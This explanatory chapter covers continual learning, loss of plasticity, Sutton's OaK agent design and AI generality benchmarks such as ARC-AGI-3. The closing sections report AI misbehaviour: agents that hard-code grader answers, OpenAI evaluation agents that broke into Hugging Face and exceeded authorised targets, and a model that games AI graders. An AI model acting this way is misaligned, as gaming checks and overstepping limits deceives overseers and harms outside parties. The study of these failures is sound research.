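Researchers usually train a network, freeze its weights and then use it. The robots, game players and language models described so far all worked this way, including those that adapted to new tasks through memory. Sutton argues that a system that stops learning can't be generally intelligent, however many tasks it trained on. He and Silver also argue that agents should get most of their knowledge from their own experience instead of human data. These claims are independent, since an agent could keep learning from human text forever, or learn only from its own experience and then stop.

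### A world bigger than the agent

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed base their case on the big world hypothesis. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton describes it as the claim that the world is massively more complex than any agent. One reason is that the world contains other agents, and two equally complex agents can't fully model each other. Every agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations, and it has to keep adjusting them because one that suits its current surroundings will be wrong elsewhere.

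Suppose an agent can store only one number, which it uses to predict a reading that is always 0 indoors and 10 outdoors. It can't tell where it is. One version keeps its number fixed at 5, the best compromise. Another moves its number a tenth of the way towards each new reading.

| Agent | Average squared error if it changes place every 1,000 steps | Average squared error if it changes place every step |
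|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Keeps adjusting | 0.5 | 27.7 |

The rules of this world never change, yet the agent that keeps learning does almost 50 times better if it stays in each place for a while. If it moves constantly, continuing to learn makes it do slightly worse. An agent that could store two numbers and see where it was could learn both readings and then stop learning. So the argument for continual learning requires that the world exceed the agent's capacity and that the agent stay in one part of it long enough to benefit from what it learns there.

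The example also shows why the Q-learning guarantee is a poor fit for a big world. The guarantee requires step sizes that shrink towards zero. With steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the agent's number would settle near 5, and the agent would lose the advantage of adjusting.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), under which large models trained on different data converge on a shared representation of reality. If this convergence continues, an agent trained in a good enough simulator might work in the real world without further training. Faster computers may not settle the question, because they also let agents sense the world in finer detail.

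Sutton thinks training on synthetic data is a mistake, because any program that generates it describes a tiny world. Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, objected that newer self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and do well. Javed replied that large teams of engineers build those simulators and fix them whenever they turn out to differ from real roads. He wants agents to learn their own simulators and correct them from experience. Javed makes a fair point about who builds and corrects the simulators, but he concedes that they are effective when people maintain them.

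### How networks lose the ability to learn

An agent can follow Sutton's advice only if its network stays able to learn new things. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia et al., 2024), a *Nature* paper that Sutton co-wrote, showed that this ability often declines in standard networks. This decline, called loss of plasticity, differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning destroys old knowledge.

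Their first test used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They paired up 1,000 classes to make about half a million possible tasks, such as telling cats from houses. The same network learned one task after another. For each task, it made 250 passes through 1,200 training images, and the researchers tested it on 200 others. Later tasks were no harder on average than earlier ones, so falling scores meant the network was getting worse at learning.

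The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers. Changing the step size affected when the decline began but didn't prevent it.

In the second test, an 18-layer network learned to recognise five classes of image, then ten, and so on up to 100. At first, it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and by 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. Forgetting was not the cause, because the network kept training on the old classes.

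The team then trained a simulated four-legged "ant" robot to walk using PPO, a policy-gradient method with a critic. When they changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps, the ant learned to walk with the initial friction but did worse after each change. More surprisingly, it also failed when the friction stayed constant. It improved for about 3 million steps, then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing in every episode. An RL agent's data changes whenever its behaviour does, so this problem can occur even when the task is fixed.

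Many units in the networks had become dormant (almost never active), and others had become too similar to one another. The weights had also grown. Random starting weights give a network varied units to build on, and long training seems to reduce that variety.

### Continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues' remedy is to keep replacing the least useful units with new random ones. Their algorithm, continual backpropagation, does the following at each step:

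1. Update all the weights by ordinary gradient descent.
2. Update a running estimate of each hidden unit's usefulness.
3. Add a small amount to a counter for each layer, equal to the replacement rate times the number of units old enough to replace.
4. When the counter passes 1, replace the least useful of those units and subtract 1 from the counter.

The usefulness u of a unit depends on its output h and its outgoing weights w:

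u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|

If a unit has an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4, its current contribution is the output times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If its usefulness was 0.1, it rises to 0.102. The usefulness of a unit that is rarely active, or whose outgoing weights are mostly close to zero, gradually falls towards zero.

A new unit gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so it has no effect on the network's output at first. Gradient descent can then increase its outgoing weights if its signal helps. Since the new unit starts with a usefulness of zero, the algorithm protects it from replacement for a set number of updates, such as 1,000 in the test with 100 classes. Replacement is rare even after that. In the same test, the replacement rate was 0.00001 and the last layer had 512 units, so the algorithm replaced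 about one of them every 200 updates.

The method performed best on the ImageNet tasks and eliminated the loss of plasticity in the 100-class test. The ant kept improving throughout 50 million steps when the floor's friction stayed constant, and it coped with changing friction with little or no loss.

Dohare and colleagues conclude that sustained learning requires a random component that gradient descent doesn't provide, but their results only partly support this. L2 regularization, which pulls every weight towards zero and involves no randomness, let networks keep improving over at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. It was less successful with the ant on a constant floor, where it kept the weights too small for the ant to commit to good behaviour. The ant results for continual backpropagation also included a little L2 regularization, because without it performance depended heavily on the settings.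 Keeping weights small clearly matters, and adding fresh random units seems to help further.

### Does the problem affect language models?

Larger networks might have enough spare capacity to avoid plasticity loss. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested this on eight language models with between 5 million and 314 million parameters, excluding token embeddings. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then Chinese, and so on through eight languages, then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy.

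Training on other languages at first made Vietnamese easier to learn, especially for the larger models. Eventually every model got slower at learning it. The decline began after the first cycle for the smallest models and after the seventh for the one with 83 million parameters. The team fitted a formula for when it begins:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

Here T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks and P is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size delays the start of the decline by about 77%. The formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion.

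Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that scale delays plasticity loss but can't prevent it. But the delay could be very long. For a model with a trillion parameters, their formula gives about 540 trillion tokens, although this extrapolates to a model over 3,000 times larger than any they tested. The effect was also fairly small, and differences between languages often obscured it. On this evidence, plasticity loss is a problem for an agent meant to learn for a lifetime, but it may not be the main reason today's large models can't learn on the job.

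They also trained three of the smaller models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and these declined too. None of the internal changes they measured, including dormant units and growing weights, explained the decline in every model. They suggest continual backpropagation as one possible remedy but did not test it.

Forgetting may be the more immediate obstacle. Javed says updating a whole model on one new example damages what it already knows. Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable", but continual backpropagation was designed for a different problem. His proposed cure also gives each weight its own step size, which the agent has to learn, so that most weights barely change when the agent learns something new.

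Sutton published a method of this kind, IDBD, for linear learners in 1992. It raises a weight's step size when successive errors keep pushing the weight in the same direction, and lowers it when they push the weight back and forth. Javed says many researchers explored related ideas between 2016 and 2018, but only for a given distribution of problems, whereas he and Sutton want a method that works on a single stream of experience. He doesn't expect such methods to work if they are simply added to an existing language model. The model would have to learn its step sizes from the start of training.

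### OaK and what exists of it

OaK (short for "options and knowledge"), Sutton's design for a complete agent, builds on continual learning. According to *The Oak Architecture*, every part of the agent keeps learning, every weight has its own learned step size, and the agent continually creates new abstractions in five steps.

Take a robot that explores a building:

1. It constructs a feature, such as a signal that is high when it is beside a door.
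2. It sets itself the subtask of making that feature high.
3. It learns an option that solves the subtask, in this case a way of getting to a door.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts where the robot will end up and how much reward it will collect on the way.
5. It plans with such models, for example by considering "go to the door, then to the charger" without working through every turn of its wheels.

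The robot can then build more abstract features from the ones that proved useful. The original reward still defines its overall goal, but the robot creates its own subtasks, so no designer has to supply a list of training tasks.

| Part of OaK | What exists |
|---|---|
| Continual learning in deep networks | Continual backpropagation, tested on images and a simulated ant |
| A learned step size for each weight | IDBD for linear learners, while a general method for deep networks is still a goal |
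| Constructing features | Random new units, but no dependable way to build high-level concepts |
| Learning options for subtasks | Methods that work when the subtask or feature is given |
| Planning with learned models | Systems that predict one move at a time, but none that plan with abstractions they invented |
| The full loop | Not yet built |

DeepMind's MuZero learned a model of board games and Atari games and planned with it, so Sutton's statement to his interviewers that there are no examples of this is too strong. Javed's narrower claim, that nobody has done this with abstractions the agent discovered for itself, is easier to defend.

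Some RL researchers doubt that designers should build in these steps. On TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning, one speaker agreed that an agent needs many of OaK's abilities but asked whether a sufficiently capable system would develop them anyway. The question is awkward for Sutton because his essay "The Bitter Lesson" warns against building human knowledge into AI. He would presumably answer that OaK specifies only how an agent forms concepts, and that the concepts themselves come from experience. Only an experiment can show whether this method scales better than a large network with fewer built-in parts.

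### The positions of Silver and Sutton

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities but is unlikely to surpass them in many important areas. They think little unused human data remains that could improve a strong agent in mathematics, coding and science, whereas an agent's own experience gets more informative as the agent improves.

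"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes agents that learn from long streams of experience instead of short conversations, act through sensors and software as well as text, and plan with models of what their actions will cause. Their rewards should come from the consequences of those actions. For example, an expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, but someone who eats the cake can report how it tastes. If the expert's judgement sets the reward, the agent is limited to recipes that the expert already appreciates.

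In a footnote, Silver and Sutton restate their 2021 hypothesis that maximising reward can produce intelligence. A single fixed reward would make an assistant hard to direct, so they suggest a second network that turns a user's goal into a reward. If someone wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps, then adjust the combination if the person is unhappy with the results.

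Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated another 100 million through RL. This shows how much experience can add, but it is weak evidence for doing without human data, since the program started from human proofs. AlphaProof also got fast, reliable feedback from a proof checker. Silver and Sutton accept that drug trials can't be rushed, so experience will accumulate much more slowly in some fields.

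In July 2026, Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab to develop these ideas. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that the lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, whereas experience replay is common in RL. The lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts. Javed considers this impossible with current memory technology but feasible in five to ten years. Sequoia, which conducted the podcast interview, is also an investor in the lab, according to *Richard Sutton's Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital* (2026).

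Sutton calls language models an amazing scientific breakthrough, but puts fluent use of language at "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence", apparently as an estimate rather than a measurement. He thinks the rest includes learning from experience, forming abstractions and planning with them.

When asked whether a single mind would do everything, Sutton said there would be one design and many minds. Javed added that no one system could learn infinitely many things. In their view, therefore, it is mainly the learning method that is general, as it was with AlphaZero, although each of their agents would be far broader than a program that plays only chess.

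Silver left DeepMind and now leads Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation. It does not appear to have published research results yet.

### The case for human data and memory

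One objection is that trial and error is too slow. An agent would need millions of years to guess the combination of the 60-switch lock, but it could read the combination in an instant. Alfred Lin, the other interviewer, similarly argued that a child at school can learn the results of 10,000 years of human discovery without repeating the work. The experiments with artificial word problems also support this objection, since reward worked only in settings that pretraining had covered at least a little.

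Sutton replied that school is a tiny part of what people learn, and that nobody can tell a child which muscles to move to say "Paris". This is a good argument about speech and walking, but it is less convincing for mathematics, because students learn theorems from other people even if they have to work out the physical skill of writing for themselves.

The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Sutton says prior knowledge and learning should be "friends", and Javed accepts any amount of pretraining as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. Both would let an agent learn from human culture as part of its experience. They object to relying on human data as the main source of further progress.

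The other reply to Sutton is that a model can learn without changing its weights. AdA discovered hidden rules using only its memory. Microsoft's *EvoLib* describes a system that extracts skills and insights from an agent's past attempts, keeps them in a library and refines them as the agent gains experience. The agent improves while the underlying model stays the same. Silver and Sutton themselves count adaptation in context as a form of learning from experience, which fits poorly with Sutton's complaint that language models don't learn because their weights never change.

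Javed thinks context is useful but not enough. He cites people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to by watching their feet. He doubts that a model could replace such a basic skill through context alone, because it can only use new context in ways its training prepared it for. AdA's results give this view some support, since it kept improving for only a limited number of trials beyond the number it had trained on.

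The limited size of the context window is a further problem. An agent that recorded ten observations a second, at one token each, would fill a million-token context in about 28 hours. A library like EvoLib's can hold the main lessons for much longer, but a skill such as balance may be hard to write down.

### Where the predictions differ

| Situation | If agents must keep changing their weights | If pretraining and memory are enough |
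|---|---|---|
| Two copies of a model do an unfamiliar job for a year, and only one can update its weights | The copy that updates its weights keeps pulling ahead | Good notes keep the gap small |
| Models become much larger | Updating weights still helps, because the world is still far bigger | The benefit shrinks as models cover more in advance |
| A robot trained in an excellent simulator enters ordinary homes | It needs lasting changes to its weights | It works at once or adapts through memory |

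If Silver and Sutton are right about human data, an agent that learns mostly from experience should eventually overtake one that depends mostly on human examples, even in fields where examples are plentiful. Their critics expect an agent that starts with little human data to still be trying to discover things that other agents have already learned from human text. Results from language models trained with reward can't easily settle the disagreement, because these models learn from both human data and experience.

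The contrast between frozen and learning models is also becoming less sharp. Huang points out that the company Cursor updates the weights of its code-completion model on its users' data. Javed accepts this as continual learning but considers it inefficient, because the model learns from everyone's data at once and a single user can't teach it something specific.

Javed expects the new algorithms to perform worse than current ones at first, so poor early results would be only weak evidence against them. A better test would be whether an agent like OaK keeps forming abstractions that help it plan as it spends more time in the same world.

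## How generality is tested and what current agents score

No one has built an agent like OaK yet, so it can't be tested. The broadest existing agents are large models whose weights stay fixed during a test. By late 2026, several had scored close to 100% on a set of games designed to make stored knowledge useless. Whether such a score is evidence of generality depends on how the testers obtained it.

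### What a test has to control

An agent can do well on new tasks for reasons other than general competence, so testers need to control at least five things:

- Distance between training and test tasks. It was small for XLand's held-out levels, for example.
- Leaks. If the training data contained the test tasks or close copies, the agent may be recalling answers.
- Practice. A score after one attempt means something different from a score after 100 attempts, as with pass@k, or after extra training on similar tasks.
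- The human baseline. A score of 50% is poor if untrained people reach 95%, and impressive if experts reach 20%.
- The software around the model, called a harness. It determines what the model can remember and which tools it has, and it may contain its designers' own ideas about how to solve the task.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a useful case because its designers tried to control all five. It comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games, 25 public and 110 private.

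The solver sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. It can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. The games are turn-based, so reflexes don't matter. The solver learns from the prompt only that this is a game and that the goal is to win, so it has to find out what the keys do, what the coloured shapes are and what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The first level of each game is easy, and in later levels the solver has to combine what it learned in earlier ones.

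The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go" to keep a model from relying on text it was trained on. A solver needs only basic ideas, for instance that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals.

To check that two games were different enough, the designers compared the programs that solve them. Two games had too much in common if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solvers combined. This is a practical way to measure the shared structure that transfer depends on. The designers also required that random play win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, except on the opening levels.

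### How the scoring works

The score depends on how few actions the solver needs. If a human baseline player completes a level in h actions and the agent takes a, the agent's score for that level is

(h/a)².

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. For example, the levels in a five-level game have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

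| Level | Human actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 100% | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | not finished | 0% | 5 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 7 out of 15, so the agent scores 47% for this game. The foundation limits the extra credit for beating the human baseline, in case an agent finds a bug that lets it complete a 20-action level in two actions. To save money, the foundation also stops an agent that has used five times as many actions as the human baseline. An agent stopped this way loses at most 4% of the credit for a level.

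Only the agent's actions in the game count toward the score, and it can reason between them for an unlimited time. The score therefore measures how much experience an agent needs, but not how much computation.

An agent that scores 100% on this test does much better than the average person. The foundation reports that people can solve every game, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished all its levels. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it, so it excludes people who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

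### Why the private games differ from the public ones

The foundation had reason to worry about leaks. While checking Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier version of the test, it found the model writing that 3 stood for green and 6 for magenta. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. The model had apparently learned the colour code from ARC puzzles in its training data.

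Keeping the exact test puzzles secret doesn't stop a company from training a model for the test. The company can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train on the successful ones. The training puzzles then become so similar to the test puzzles that the model hardly has to adapt. The foundation believes this happened with its first two tests, whether or not anyone intended it.

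For ARC-AGI-3, the designers therefore made the private games harder than the public ones, with mostly different mechanics. Official scores come only from the private games. This limits the problem but can't eliminate it, because AI companies have been able to study the public games since March 2026 and could have built many similar ones of their own.

Being able to solve static abstract puzzles evidently doesn't make a model good at exploring an unfamiliar game. In ARC Prize's table of results, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% on the older ARC-AGI-2, which uses static puzzles, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar games. DeepSeek's October model scores 78.1% and 5.81% on the same two tests.

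### From under 1% to 79%

Progress on the private games was very fast.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead in July to better reasoning. The September figures are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the standard scores for November are from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) and *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). ARC Prize doesn't name the setup behind Fable's 97.7% in its results table, but it is almost certainly an adapted one.

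The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. OpenAI found in July that this harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of a long game's history. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old history instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a shared setup with no company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

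GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that memory accounts for most of the difference. In the adapted setup it scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best score in the standard setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* correctly reports that the same weights produced both 62.7% and 99.9%. But the adapted setup adds no knowledge of the games. It lets the model keep its own thoughts from one move to the next, as the human testers could, so the adapted score is probably the better estimate of the model's ability. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies.

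A harness that contains strategies for the games can raise a model's score on one game without helping on another. With a harness that researchers at Duke University wrote with a few public games in mind, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game and use it to plan. Their score of about 99% is impressive engineering, but it comes from public games, on which the foundation's demonstration program scores 100% by replaying human moves.

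### What GPT-6 Astra did in the games

In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a frontier model has worked out the rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even when it succeeded.

In the standard setup, where its notes are visible, Astra recorded objects, rules and plans in a shorthand it made up for each game. Richens and colleagues had proved only that a competent agent's policy contains a model of its environment. Astra wrote out a model of the game in its notes and appears to have used it to plan.

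The results are less favorable on cost. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game, whereas the human testers earned between $13 and $18 per game.

Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, greeted the launch of GPT-6 Astra with those words. ARC Prize calls the model's result on its games a major milestone but doesn't call the model AGI, because the games have fixed rules, clear endings and a narrow format. Marcus (2026), in the sceptical but fairly admiring *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, thinks the key question is how robustly the model can build models of the world, but testing it on more games of the same kind can't settle that.

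### Paid work and uneven skills

OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Remote Labor Index comes closer to testing that. It gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for the model of that name, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each reached about 21%.

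A sixteenfold rise in 13 months is remarkable, though the best agent still fails on most projects. The index has the opposite strengths and weaknesses to ARC-AGI-3. Its projects are realistic and varied, but nobody outside the AI companies can tell how much similar work the models were trained on.

There are also signs of transfer to physical tasks. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at controlling robots, including on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. It scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, which simulates a robot with two arms, and beat most systems built specifically for robots. That is hard to explain as a narrow skill, although the model may have seen relevant text, code and images in pretraining.

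Progress on one test often doesn't show up on another. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, scored 53 on an index of coding ability, the same as its predecessor. Mowshowitz finds that Fable 5.2 improves greatly on Opus 5.5 in some tests and hardly at all in others.

According to TecStudio, some users also complained that GPT-6.2 Astra stopped to ask odd questions and kept repeating the same steps during long everyday tasks.

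### Why these scores don't isolate reward

None of these results shows how much of a model's competence came from reward. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. AI companies publish little about what they train their models on, so outsiders can't tell which tasks the models were rewarded for or whether any resembled the ARC games.

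There is some indirect evidence that reward matters. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that base models still do poorly on even its first, easiest test unless they can reason at length before answering, and companies train that kind of reasoning with verifiable rewards. But reasoning models differ from base models in other ways, including the worked examples they are trained to imitate.

The winner of a contest in the summer of 2025 used RL to train a small image network, with no language model. The network predicted which actions would change the screen, and those predictions guided which actions to explore. This entry scored 12.58% on three hidden preview games, more than any frontier model scored on the full test at launch, though the full test used different games. Its method was closer to efficient search than to understanding a game and planning ahead, which may be why such methods didn't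 produce the later scores.

As with GEA, the direct test would be to compare scores before and after the RL stage, here with the same harness both times. This would cost a company little compared with training, and the result would be more informative on this question than another record score.

### When a capable agent pursues the wrong goal

A high score can also hide that an agent learned a different goal from the one its designers intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) calls this goal misgeneralisation. Its best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin.

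In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right end, and the agent learned to get there reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It still dodged obstacles skilfully, so it had kept its skills but had learned something like "go to the end" instead of "get the coin".

The reward couldn't have prevented this, because both rules earn the same reward when the coin is always at the end. Procgen's standard test wouldn't have detected it either, because new levels from the same generator also have the coin at the end. The agent would score well on them, and its generalisation gap would look small. The problem appears only in tests that put the coin somewhere else.

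Varied training helps here too. When the researchers moved the coin in as few as 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it considerably less often. But they knew which two goals to separate, whereas the designers of a general agent trained on thousands of tasks may not know which features have always coincided with reward.

### When an agent exploits the grader

In CoinRun, the agent has a real skill but uses it to pursue the wrong goal, whereas an agent that exploits its grader may lack the skill. Suppose a task is to write a sorting program, and the grader checks it on three lists. A program that sorts any list passes, but so does one that just contains the three correct answers. Training with a verifiable reward makes both kinds of program more likely, because both receive a reward of 1.

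Undetected cheating can greatly inflate a score. If an agent solves 40% of tasks properly and cheats on half of the rest, its reported success rate is 70%.

In an extreme case in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI then built a test in which agents face difficult or impossible tasks. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

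The difference between the two models suggests that current training methods don't inevitably produce such behaviour. If other tests show the same difference, a benchmark score may deserve more trust from one model than the same score from another. But this was OpenAI's own test of one kind of overreach, and an agent can also raise its score in subtler ways. Mowshowitz finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly and poor at working out what the user wanted. An answer can earn a high rating this way without breaking any rule, so a test for cheating may miss it. The risk is greatest where another model judges the work, and much smaller in ARC-AGI-3, where a program checks whether the agent has finished the level and counts its actions.
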